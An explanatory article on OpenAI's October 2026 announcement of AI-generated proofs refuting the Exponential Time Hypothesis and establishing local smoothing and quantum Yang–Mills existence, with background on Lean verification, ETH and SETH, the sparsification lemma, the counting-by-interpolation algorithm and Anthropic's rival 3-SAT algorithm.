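# OpenAI's October 2026 results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, local smoothing and quantum Yang–Mills theory

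## What OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased AI models had settled long-standing problems in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. The models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which limits how long a wave can stay sharply focused. They disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes time that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also proved that certain four-dimensional quantum field theories exist as exact mathematical objects. These include quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them, and pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks.

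OpenAI had made two other large mathematical announcements in the preceding seven weeks. On 8 September it presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covered the quarrel that followed over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with manuscripts on hundreds of open problems. It tried a different approach on 26 October. That day's post, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described the new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reported that OpenAI had asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise the study of each result. On their advice, OpenAI released each result by a different route.

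### What came out that day, and when the proofs were made

OpenAI published informal and formal proofs for local smoothing and ETH in its public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The informal proofs give the model's arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, and the formal proofs are versions in the programming language Lean that a computer can check line by line. For physics, OpenAI published the claim and the names of the experts but no proof, because the physicists it had approached wanted to check the material first. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes OpenAI's post in detail.

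The physics proofs were by far the oldest of the three results. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) gives OpenAI's dates for them, and both Chinese reports give the same dates for the other two results.

| Result | Informal proof | Formal proof | Published on 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | 9 September | 16 October | neither |
| QCD exists | 18 September | no date given | neither |
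| ETH is false | 16 October | 17 October | both |
| Local smoothing holds in all dimensions | 18 October | 19 October | both |

The 16 October date in the table almost certainly belongs to the formalisation of pure Yang–Mills theory, and nothing ties it to QCD. OpenAI's chronology, as 张 relays it, lists the Yang–Mills proof, then the QCD proof, then a formalisation finished on 16 October, but doesn't specify which theorem was formalised. The best evidence comes from the physicists who received the material. In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking "the Lean proof of the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory" and comparing it with the informal treatment. They mentioned no Lean proof for QCD. On 25 November the same committee released everything it still held and referred to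 "various Lean proofs", so by then there was more than one. But these could all be proofs of versions of the Yang–Mills theorem, and the committee's phrase doesn't date them.

At the time of the announcement, the claim about pure Yang–Mills theory had a machine-checked proof. OpenAI also announced results for QCD and for a still larger unified theory containing the fields of the Standard Model of particle physics, but the only dated support for these is an informal proof.

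OpenAI's models took about a day to turn the informal proofs of local smoothing and of the ETH result into formal ones. For Yang–Mills theory, the formal proof came 37 days after the informal one. The construction may be that much harder to formalise, or OpenAI may have started formalising it late; the dates alone don't show which. They do show that OpenAI already had both informal physics proofs when it released its collection of 6 October, and that it held the ETH result for only ten days before announcing it.

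### The models, the computing and the human part

OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it obtained these results than about the results themselves. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, attributes the ETH proof simply to the company's "models". Neither 杨 nor 张 reports a model's name, a prompt, how much computing was used or how many attempts failed.

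The two earlier announcements give some idea of what the models may be. According to Axios, OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". When the company released the October collection, it credited "an internal frontier model" and linked that phrase to its Navier–Stokes announcement, which suggests that the same model produced both. The informal Yang–Mills proof dates from the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, so that model is a natural candidate for this proof too. It is a weaker candidate for the two results from mid-October, because OpenAI could have trained or adapted another model in the intervening five weeks.

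The amount of computing is even harder to guess, because the two precedents differ so much. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model working on a task together. TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem* adds that the Lean check took a further 17 hours. For the 6 October collection, OpenAI put the average at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. Ten thousand agents for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours. An agent-hour is not the same unit as an hour of ChatGPT Pro, but the two efforts must still differ by several orders of magnitude, and the results of 26 October could fall anywhere between them.

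The number of attempts behind the three later results is also unknown. In the earlier collection, the model made headway on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and that total helps an outsider judge how reliable the model is. Failed attempts don't make a correct proof less correct, but their number matters to anyone using the announcement to estimate how such a model would do on a new problem.

Someone at OpenAI presumably chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and staff may have done more, such as picking among outputs or steering the formalisation. How much they did is not public. Even for the October collection, OpenAI released prompts for only ten proofs, as Leech and colleagues point out, along with ten summaries of the model's attempts.

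The role of outside experts is clearer. In the two cases for which 杨 gives the order of events, ETH and local smoothing, OpenAI approached them only after it had both an informal and a formal proof, so they did not help find the arguments. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, the three computer scientists who agreed to lead the study of the ETH result, said in an open letter that nobody should read their involvement as certification, 张 reports. The physics proofs did rely on earlier human work in the literature. They follow a method that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Bałaban developed, and the physics committee later concluded that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests.

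### What Lean checks

Because readers can't see the models' inner workings, they have to judge the results by the proofs. Errors in an informal proof have to be caught by its readers, and long proofs are exhausting to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who in 2013 announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Models make mistakes too. According to the notes to OpenAI's repository, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within four days of the 6 October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

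Lean removes this kind of doubt. A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem statement that uses them, and a proof. Lean expands the proof into very small steps, and a compact program at its core, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the theorem. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the file, or on how plausible the argument looks. The kernel guarantees that the theorem, exactly as the file states it, follows from the definitions and the axioms.

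A reader can then skip the proof, which can be very long. When the AI company Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, the result ran to some 13 million lines. People still have to find out which axioms the proof uses and decide whether the formal statement means what its author announced.

Checking the axioms is the easier job. Lean lets an author declare any sentence an axiom, including the one that needs proving, and the kernel will then accept a one-line "proof" that cites it. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave a gap in an argument. The command `#print axioms` exposes both by listing every assumption on which a theorem depends. In ordinary mathematics the list should contain at most three standard entries: the axiom of choice, a principle about when statements count as equal, and another about when elements of a quotient do. A `sorry`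 anywhere in the proof or the results it uses appears on the list under its own name. Sceptics can also run the proof through an independent checker in case the kernel has a bug.

No command settles what a statement means. Here is a complete Lean file with a grand title:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∨ Nat.Prime p :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Or.inl (Nat.lt_add_one n)⟩
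```

The second line of the theorem means that for every whole number n there is a whole number p that is larger than n *or* prime. The last line proves this by taking p to be n + 1, which is larger than n. The proof is valid and uses no dubious axiom, but it has nothing to do with primes. Euclid's theorem needs *and* (`∧`) where the file has *or* (`∨`), and the proof would fail if that symbol were changed. The name `infinitely_many_primes` is only a label and doesn't affect Lean's check.

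The slip is easy to see in a statement this short, but the formal statements behind real research are longer, and most of their content sits inside definitions that rest on other definitions. An error in one of the underlying definitions can make a theorem trivial, or change what it is about, and the proof will still pass Lean's checks. When Leech and colleagues reviewed the 6 October collection, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), a group of leading Lean experts, are generally optimistic about AI in mathematics and sympathetic to formalising all of it. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do so as fast as possible, and think that a poor job would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

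The results of 26 October include two real cases of a formal statement weaker than the claim beside it. The ETH case is harmless. As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, the Lean theorem concerns an algorithm that counts the solutions of a logical formula with n variables. Apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the input, its running time is at most

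2^O(n · (log log n)² / √(log n)).

The informal manuscript contains a sharper bound, with log log n in place of (log log n)². Refuting ETH only requires the exponent divided by n to tend to zero, which holds for both bounds because √(log n) eventually outgrows any power of log log n. The formal proof is therefore enough to refute ETH, and only the sharper running time depends on the informal manuscript. Readers still have to check that the formal proof file uses the usual encoding of formulas, model of a computer and measure of running time. This is a modest task because computer scientists agree on all three.

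Yang–Mills theory is a harder case, because it takes a good deal of mathematics to specify what it would mean for an object to be that theory. The physics committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered had a valid proof but was "a bit too weak" to establish this. The physicists wrote stronger tests of their own, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Douglas and colleagues wrote afterwards that, for a problem of this kind, a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

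## What the Exponential Time Hypothesis says

ETH is a claim about 3-SAT, a problem whose variables can each be true or false. Each instance is a formula made of clauses, and each clause lists at most three conditions, of which at least one has to hold. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z)

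The task is to decide whether some setting of x, y and z makes every clause true. Suppose x is true. The second clause then forces y to be true, the third forces z to be true, and the fourth clause fails. So x must be false, which satisfies the second and fourth clauses. If z were also false, y would have to be true for the first clause and false for the third, so z must be true. With x false and z true, all four clauses hold for either value of y. Two of the eight possible settings therefore work, and the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fifth clause, (x ∨ ¬z), rules out both settings and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

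A k-CNF formula has up to k variables or negated variables in each clause, and k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable. As Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, while 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and would prove P = NP.

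Brute force always works, because a computer can try all 2^n settings of the n variables. For 100 variables that is about 10^30 settings. Checking each one takes time polynomial in the length of the formula. The running times below leave out this factor because the exponential part soon becomes much larger.

### The two hypotheses and the order of their quantifiers

By the late 1990s computer scientists had found a series of algorithms for k-SAT that beat brute force, each running in time 2^(δn) for a smaller constant δ than the last. In *Complexity of k-SAT*, Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999) defined s_k as the infimum of all δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(δn), which is the limit on how far better algorithms can lower δ. Brute force shows that s_k is at most 1, and s_k can't fall as k grows, because every k-CNF formula is also a (k+1)-CNF formula.

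ETH is the claim that s_3 > 0. This means there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The same c must hold for all algorithms. If each algorithm could have its own c, the claim would be compatible with an endless series of algorithms running in time 1.1^n, 1.01^n, 1.001^n and so on. Each of these running times is exponential, but if the whole series existed, s_3 would be zero and ETH would be false. Disproving ETH therefore requires showing that for *every* ε > 0 some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn).

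Some authors use a slightly weaker version of ETH, which rules out only a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The difference doesn't matter for the October result, because OpenAI's model found such an algorithm.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) says that s_k tends to 1 as k grows. Equivalently, for every ε > 0 there is a clause width k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). The width k must depend on ε, because researchers already had algorithms that beat 2^n by an exponential factor at each fixed width. They did not have an algorithm for every width whose running time was c^n with the same c < 2.

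SETH began as a remark in a list of open problems. In the journal version of *On the Complexity of k-SAT* (2001), Impagliazzo and Paturi wrote that it was "reasonable to believe" the limit of s_k is 1, and asked for a proof from ETH or another plausible assumption. Their main theorem was weaker. If ETH holds, then s_k is at most (1 − d/k) times its limit for some constant d > 0, so it never reaches the limit and must increase infinitely often as k grows. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), Stearns and Hunt proposed a related conjecture in 1990, that satisfiability needs nearly exponential time in the length of the formula. This is a weaker claim than ETH, and the new algorithm does not refute it.

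### The sparsification lemma

SETH looks stronger than ETH, but the implication takes some work. One has to show that a very fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give one for k-SAT. The usual way to convert wide clauses into narrow ones is to split them with new variables. For instance, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) becomes

(a ∨ b ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ c ∨ q) ∧ (¬q ∨ d ∨ e).

If a to e are all false, the first clause forces p to be true, the second forces q to be true and the third is false; otherwise some choice of p and q makes all three true. But replacing each clause this way adds two new variables. A formula with 100 variables can contain about 2.4 billion different clauses of width five, so it could become a 3-CNF formula with nearly five billion variables. An algorithm that is fast relative to that number is too slow to be useful when its running time is measured against the original 100.

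Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had already removed this obstacle in work that first appeared in 1998. They prove their sparsification lemma in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (2001). By this lemma, for every k and every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that any k-CNF formula on n variables is equivalent to an OR of at most 2^(εn) k-CNF formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. An algorithm can produce these formulas in about 2^(εn) time.

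The proof uses a branching procedure. Suppose a formula contains many clauses with a common part, such as (x ∨ a ∨ b), (x ∨ c ∨ d) and (x ∨ e ∨ f). Any assignment that satisfies the formula makes either x true or all the remainders (a ∨ b), (c ∨ d) and (e ∨ f) true. The procedure makes two copies of the formula, adds x to one and the remainders to the other, and deletes the original clauses from both, since the additions imply them. It repeats this on each copy until no large group of clauses shares a common part. No variable then occurs in very many clauses, so each resulting formula is sparse.

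Most of the proof shows that this doesn't create too many copies. Each time the procedure adds remainders, it adds a large batch of shorter clauses. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that the total number of clauses added on the way to any final copy is at most a constant times n, so the procedure can add only a few batches. The choices made along the way determine each final copy, and because so few of them can add a batch, the number of copies stays below 2^(εn). A smaller ε requires larger batches, and so a larger C.

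The lemma gives a short proof that SETH implies ETH. Suppose that ETH is false. A 5-CNF formula can be sparsified into at most 2^(εn) formulas with Cn clauses each, and splitting their clauses as above gives 3-CNF formulas with at most (1 + 2C)n variables each. Some algorithm then solves 3-SAT on m variables in 2^(εm/(1 + 2C)) steps, so it takes at most 2^(εn) steps for each formula and 2^(2εn) for all of them. As ε was arbitrary, s_5 = 0. The same argument gives s_k = 0 for every k, so the limit is 0 and SETH is false too. OpenAI's algorithm handles every fixed k directly, so its result doesn't need this argument, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

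The lemma also implies that k-SAT has an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables, n, if and only if it has one that is subexponential in the number of clauses, m. This is because m is at most a constant times n after sparsification, and n is at most km once variables that occur in no clause are removed. The equivalence made ETH useful outside logic. The standard translation of 3-SAT into a graph problem creates a few vertices per clause, so without the lemma a lower bound in terms of n would imply little about graphs.

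### What a smaller base buys

The MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams describes the easiest way to beat brute force in Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*. A clause with three variables rules out one of their eight settings. An algorithm can try the other seven, simplify the formula and repeat, which takes 7^(n/3) steps, or about 1.913^n.

In 1997 Paturi, Pavel Pudlák and Zane introduced an algorithm that goes through the variables in random order, setting each by a coin toss unless a clause has already forced its value. Each forced variable removes a coin toss that could go wrong, so a run is more likely to find a solution. With Michael Saks they improved this in 1998 by first deriving extra clauses from the formula, which force more variables. Uwe Schöning's algorithm of 1999 is simpler. It starts from a random setting, picks a clause that fails, flips one of that clause's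 variables at random, and continues for about 3n flips before starting again. In any given solution, at least one of the clause's three variables has a different value, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving the setting closer to that solution. This is enough to find a solution after about (4/3)^n attempts.

The table gives bases for 3-SAT, mostly from Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, and the running time each implies for 100 variables at a billion steps per second.

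| Algorithm | Base | Steps for n = 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618 | 7.9 × 10^20 | 25,000 years |
| Paturi, Pudlák and Zane, 1997 | 1.588 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 4,000 years |
| Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, 1998 | 1.362 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 7 hours |
| Schöning, 1999 | 1.333 | 3.1 × 10^12 | 52 minutes |
| Hertli, 2011 | 1.307 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 7 minutes |

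Timon Hertli's entry is a better analysis of the 1998 algorithm, whose inventors had proved the base 1.307 only for formulas with exactly one solution. Later improvements were tiny. The algorithms from 1997 onwards use randomness, but Seto's list also includes deterministic ones, the best of which has base 1.328 and dates from 2018.

These are enormous gains, but none of them is evidence against ETH. The base 1.307 is 2^0.386, so Hertli's result shows that s_3 is at most 0.386, which is compatible with any positive value below that. The number of steps still grows exponentially. Doubling the number of variables squares it, so the seven minutes for n = 100 become nearly six million years for n = 200. Refuting ETH would require bases arbitrarily close to 1, so even a base of 1.0001 would not be enough.

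These algorithms did not threaten SETH either, because their advantage shrinks as clauses get longer. The 1997 algorithm runs in time 2^(n − n/k), so the base is 1.588 for k = 3, 1.866 for k = 10 and 1.986 for k = 100. Williams notes in the interview that every known type of k-SAT algorithm behaved this way.

### Who believed it

Nobody had a proof of either hypothesis. A proof of ETH would also prove P ≠ NP, so the lack of one was hardly evidence against ETH. People did occasionally claim to have proved an exponential lower bound for satisfiability. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) objected that one such published article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

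The case for ETH was that people had failed to find subexponential algorithms for many separate problems. Impagliazzo and Paturi listed the best algorithms of the time for two graph problems, with running times of 1.2108^n for finding a largest independent set (a set of vertices with no edges between them) and 1.3446^n for colouring a graph with three colours. Different people had tried different methods on these problems, and all their algorithms took exponential time. By the sparsification lemma, a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for both problems, and for a large class of others. Impagliazzo and Paturi regarded this as "at least intuitive evidence" that no such algorithm exists. The argument has some force, but people would also have failed if a subexponential method existed and nobody in any of these fields had thought of it.

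Most of the openly expressed doubt was about SETH. Williams wrote in his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he believed it was false, and called this a minority opinion. He told Peterman that he originally doubted it because other NP-complete problems had algorithms exponentially faster than brute force, and he saw no reason why general satisfiability should be an exception. His failed attempts to refute SETH led him to other theorems. Seto didn't believe SETH either, and had a research grant to try to disprove it, but admitted having no real grounds for this view.

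Williams, a prominent sceptic of SETH, later gave rough probabilities of 80% for P ≠ NP, 70% for ETH and 25% for SETH, which Seto reproduces. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, these figures leave 10% for the case in which P ≠ NP but ETH is false. So despite doubting SETH, Williams thought ETH was very likely true if P ≠ NP.

Williams's low figures reflected his view, which he explained to Peterman, that new algorithms often astonish people, whereas new lower bounds usually confirm what everyone expected. Fortnow disagreed in a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, arguing that some proofs since the early 1990s had been surprising but the theorems had not. He thought Williams's 20% for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. Fortnow was writing about P versus NP, which remains open, but the refutation of ETH is the kind of surprise Williams had in mind.

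Impagliazzo was more cautious about ETH than many who built on it. Williams recalls him stressing that he and Paturi had chosen the word "hypothesis" over "conjecture". According to the abstract of his 2012 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, the hypotheses have many consequences whether they are true or false. In the lecture, Impagliazzo put the odds at about 50–50.

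## The algorithm that disproves the hypothesis

The main theorem in OpenAI's ETH manuscript, which the company revised on 25 October, is about counting solutions. For each fixed k, there is a deterministic algorithm that takes a k-CNF formula with n variables and m clauses and counts the settings that satisfy it. The algorithm needs only a polynomial amount of memory, and its running time is at most

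(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The constants in the two O's depend on k. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the exponent improves to O(n / √(log n)).

A formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero, so the algorithm also solves 3-SAT. The ratio of the exponent to n tends to zero, which refutes ETH, but it falls very slowly. Ignoring the hidden constant, the ratio is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100. As Brunner and colleagues point out, the exponent is n^(1−o(1)), so it eventually exceeds n^c for every fixed c below 1.

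The manuscript contains two algorithms. The main text presents one that uses interpolation, the reconstruction of a curve from information at a few points. Its exponent, n(log log n)²/√(log n), is slightly weaker than the theorem's. An algorithm in an appendix achieves the theorem's bound by a different method. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the interpolation algorithm using little more than school algebra.

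### Counting with polynomials

The algorithm starts by writing the count as a sum. Each clause gets a score of 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the score of (x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) is

1 − (1 − x) · y · (1 − z),

because the subtracted product equals 1 only when x is false, y is true and z is false, which is the one combination that breaks the clause. The product of all the clauses' scores is 1 for a satisfying setting and 0 for any other. Adding up this product over all 2^n settings therefore gives the count.

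Computing the sum term by term is brute force. It would take much less computation if the variables fell into separate groups and no clause contained variables from two of them, because one could then count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts. With two groups of 50 variables, one would try 2 · 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard formulas rarely split like this. In a random formula, a large share of the clauses link two groups, however one divides the variables.

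Scores help because they are polynomials, so they are still defined when a variable takes a value other than 0 or 1. OpenAI's algorithm adds a parameter T to the formula and replaces each variable in each clause with a blend of several variables, in proportions that depend on T. At T = 0 every blend is the original variable, so the sum is the count. At certain other values of T, the formula nearly splits into groups and the sum takes less computation. The sum doesn't count anything at those values, but it is a polynomial in T, so enough information about it at other values of T determines its value at T = 0.

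### A toy formula

Dias and Lima's example is (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). It has five solutions, four with y true and one with y false and both x and z true. The two clauses share y, so the formula doesn't split. We replace y with (1 − T)·y + T·z, but only in the second clause. The six settings below satisfy the first clause, and the other two contribute nothing to the sum.

| x | y | z | Score of the second clause |
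|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − T |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − T |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores add up to 5 − 2T. At T = 0 this is 5, the true count. At T = 1 the second clause becomes (z ∨ z), so the variables split into the groups {x, y} and {z}. Three settings of the first group satisfy its clause and one setting of the second does, which gives 3 · 1 = 3, the same as 5 − 2T at T = 1.

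To find the count, the algorithm needs the slope as well as the value 3 at T = 1, because many lines pass through that point. The blend changes at the rate z − y, which involves both groups again, but the slope can still be computed from separate counts. The second clause's score changes at the rate (1 − z)(z − y), which equals −y · (1 − z) because z is 0 or 1. Two settings of {x, y} satisfy the first clause with y true, and one setting of {z} has z false, so the slope is −(2 · 1) = −2. Going back one unit from the value 3 along this slope gives the count, 5.

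For a real formula the polynomial has a very high degree, so the algorithm needs its value and a large number of derivatives at each of several points. Each further derivative involves more variables from other groups, which makes it slow to compute.

### Cuts and summaries

In the toy formula, y has weight 1 − T in the second clause, so setting T = 1 makes the weight zero and cuts the link between the clauses. In general, the weight of a variable in its own clause is a polynomial in T that equals 1 at T = 0. If its degree is at most R, it is zero for at most R values of T. For large n, OpenAI's algorithm uses many more than R points, so each link is cut at only a small fraction of them, and a typical point cuts only a small fraction of the links.

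Summaries deal with most of the others. A summary is a whole number that depends on the variables of one group, such as how many of them are true. Clauses assigned to other groups may use the summary but not the individual variables. Suppose a clause uses the blend (a + b + c)/3 in place of a variable a from another group. Evaluating the clause then requires knowing only how many of a, b and c are true. That number has four possible values, whereas the three variables have eight possible settings. For a blend of 100 variables, there would be 101 possible values and 2^100 possible settings.

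At each point, the algorithm goes through every combination of values the summaries could take. Once these values are fixed, the groups are independent, so the algorithm can sum over each group separately and multiply the results. Each sum includes only the settings that produce those values.

### Choosing the parameters

The interpolation algorithm first rewrites the formula so that each variable occurs at most three times. This gives at most 3n occurrences, and each adds at most R to the degree of the polynomial in T, so the degree is at most 3nR. If the algorithm uses p points, it needs about q = 3nR/p derivatives at each. The algorithm uses r groups of at most 2n/r variables each. The total work at each point is the product of three factors; in the table, δ stands for q/n.

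| Work at each point | Number of steps | Why it is subexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the settings of one group | 2^(2n/r) | r grows with n |
| Trying the values of the summaries | 2^O(n/r) | there are few summaries |
| Computing the derivatives | 2^O(n · δ · log(1/δ)) | δ tends to zero |

The manuscript's construction needs about 2n/(r log n) summaries in total. Each can take at most n^(1/128) values, up to a constant factor, so it holds roughly (log n)/128 bits. The factors of log n cancel, so the total is on the order of n/r bits.

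To compute the derivatives, the algorithm evaluates a restricted sum for every set of up to q variables and every setting of those variables. This would be no better than brute force if q were half of n, but there are far fewer small sets. For a small fraction δ, there are about 2^(n · δ · log(1/δ)) ways to choose δn of the n variables, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

The manuscript sets R to about √(log n), the number of points p to about log n / log log n, and the number of groups r to about √(log n) / (log log n)². The fraction δ is then of order log log n / √(log n), and log(1/δ) is of order log log n. Their product has the same order as 1/r, so all three exponents are of order

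n · (log log n)² / √(log n).

Brute force tries every setting of all n variables. The algorithm is faster because each kind of work in the table amounts to a search over only a fraction of the variables, and that fraction shrinks as n grows. Shrinking all three kinds of work together is difficult because smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer summaries or fewer points requires more derivatives. Dias and Lima consider the construction that controls all three at once to be the main technical part of the roughly sixty-page proof.

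They also prove that this version of the method has a limit, because there is always at least one point where the algorithm cuts at most q links. The product of the weights that all the variables have in their own clauses is a polynomial that equals 1 at T = 0, and its degree is low enough for the interpolation rule to be exact. If the algorithm cut more than q links at every point, the product and its first q derivatives would be zero at every point, and the rule would return 0 at T = 0 instead of 1.

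At that point, a densely connected formula requires large groups, a lot of interaction between groups or many derivatives. For nearly all random 3-CNF formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the algorithm takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0. Easy formulas can also take many steps. In the chain (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ …, a variable can be true only if all earlier ones are, so there are exactly n + 1 solutions, but this version of the algorithm would still take at least 2^(c·n^(1/3)) steps to count them. The algorithm is faster than brute force because it balances the different contributions to its running time, and it makes no use of a formula's simplicity.

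### From sparse formulas to all formulas

To limit each variable to three occurrences, the algorithm uses an old trick due to Craig Tovey. If x occurs in s clauses, it gives each clause its own copy, x₁ to x_s, and adds the clauses

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ … ∧ (¬x_s ∨ x₁).

If one copy is true, the next must be true, and so on around the circle, so all the copies agree. Each copy occurs twice in the circle and once in an original clause. The new formula has the same number of solutions as the old one. If the old formula has at most a constant times n clauses, the number of variables grows by at most a constant factor.

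Together with the sparsification lemma, this is enough to refute ETH. The algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps on each of the lemma's 2^(εn) sparse formulas, so the total is 2^(εn + o(n)), and ε can be arbitrarily small. Counting solutions, rather than just deciding whether any exist, requires a version of the lemma in which no two sparse formulas share a solution, so that their counts can be added. Brunner and colleagues use this version for their own results and credit it to 2014 work by Dell and others.

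A single algorithm with an explicit running time requires more care, because ε then has to shrink as n grows. As it does, the sparse formulas gain clauses and each variable needs more copies. By this route, the manuscript obtains only the exponent

n · (log log n)^(k+1) / (log n)^(1/(2k)).

For 3-SAT, the denominator in the exponent is the sixth root of log n, instead of the square root in the main theorem. The running time is still subexponential, but the bound is much weaker.

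To recover the square root, the main text replaces clauses with parity checks. Each check tests whether the number of broken clauses in a short list is even, and error-correcting codes determine the lists. Variables occur more often in these checks than in the original clauses, by a factor polynomial in log n, which would normally raise the degree of the polynomial in T by a similar factor. The algorithm avoids most of this increase by discarding terms divisible by a high power of two. The number of derivatives therefore stays small enough for the exponent n(log log n)²/√(log n) to hold for every k-CNF formula.

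The algorithm in the appendix represents the formula as a tensor network, a collection of tables with shared indices. When there are not too many clauses, the network has one table per clause, and further tables make all occurrences of a variable agree. The sum over the shared indices is the number of solutions. The algorithm recursively divides the network into 64 groups at each step. It also uses a form of interpolation, but recovers the answer only modulo a power of two, which suffices if the power is larger than any possible count. It takes more derivatives at some points than at others, depending on how many times two divides the value of T, and has a different way of handling them. This method removes one factor of log log n, and removes both when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n.

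### What was already known

Most of the techniques in the proof already existed. According to Dias and Lima, counting with polynomial identities goes back to Leslie Valiant's work on the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Sparsification and Tovey's copies were standard tools. Radu Curticapean had used a form of interpolation to prove lower bounds on the difficulty of counting problems, whereas OpenAI's model used interpolation to make counting faster.

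Williams and others had also used polynomials to beat brute force by substantial margins on many problems. For systems of polynomial equations modulo two, their method gave running times of the form 2^((1−ε)n), which save only a fixed fraction of the exponent. The main text appears to be new in combining blends that change with T and summaries that keep the groups nearly independent, chosen so that the saving grows with n.

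### Anthropic's proof

Anthropic released a second disproof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), within hours of OpenAI's announcement. It appeared on the preprint site Hexagon at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, the evening of 26 October in California. Like OpenAI's, its algorithm is deterministic and counts solutions. Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the algorithm's exponents as O(km / √(log m)) for m clauses and O(k²n · log log n / √(log n)) for n variables. For fixed k, the second is the same as OpenAI's.

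Anthropic's algorithm uses a different method from the interpolation in OpenAI's main text. It reduces the problem to what Majdoddin calls a clique sum, which has K nodes and a string of bits on the connection between every two of them. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its connections. A choice of all the strings therefore determines one entry in each table, and the clique sum is the product of these K entries, added up over all choices. For example, a node can represent a batch of clauses. Its table then has a 1 for every setting that satisfies the batch and a 0 for every other, and each string holds the variables that two batches share.

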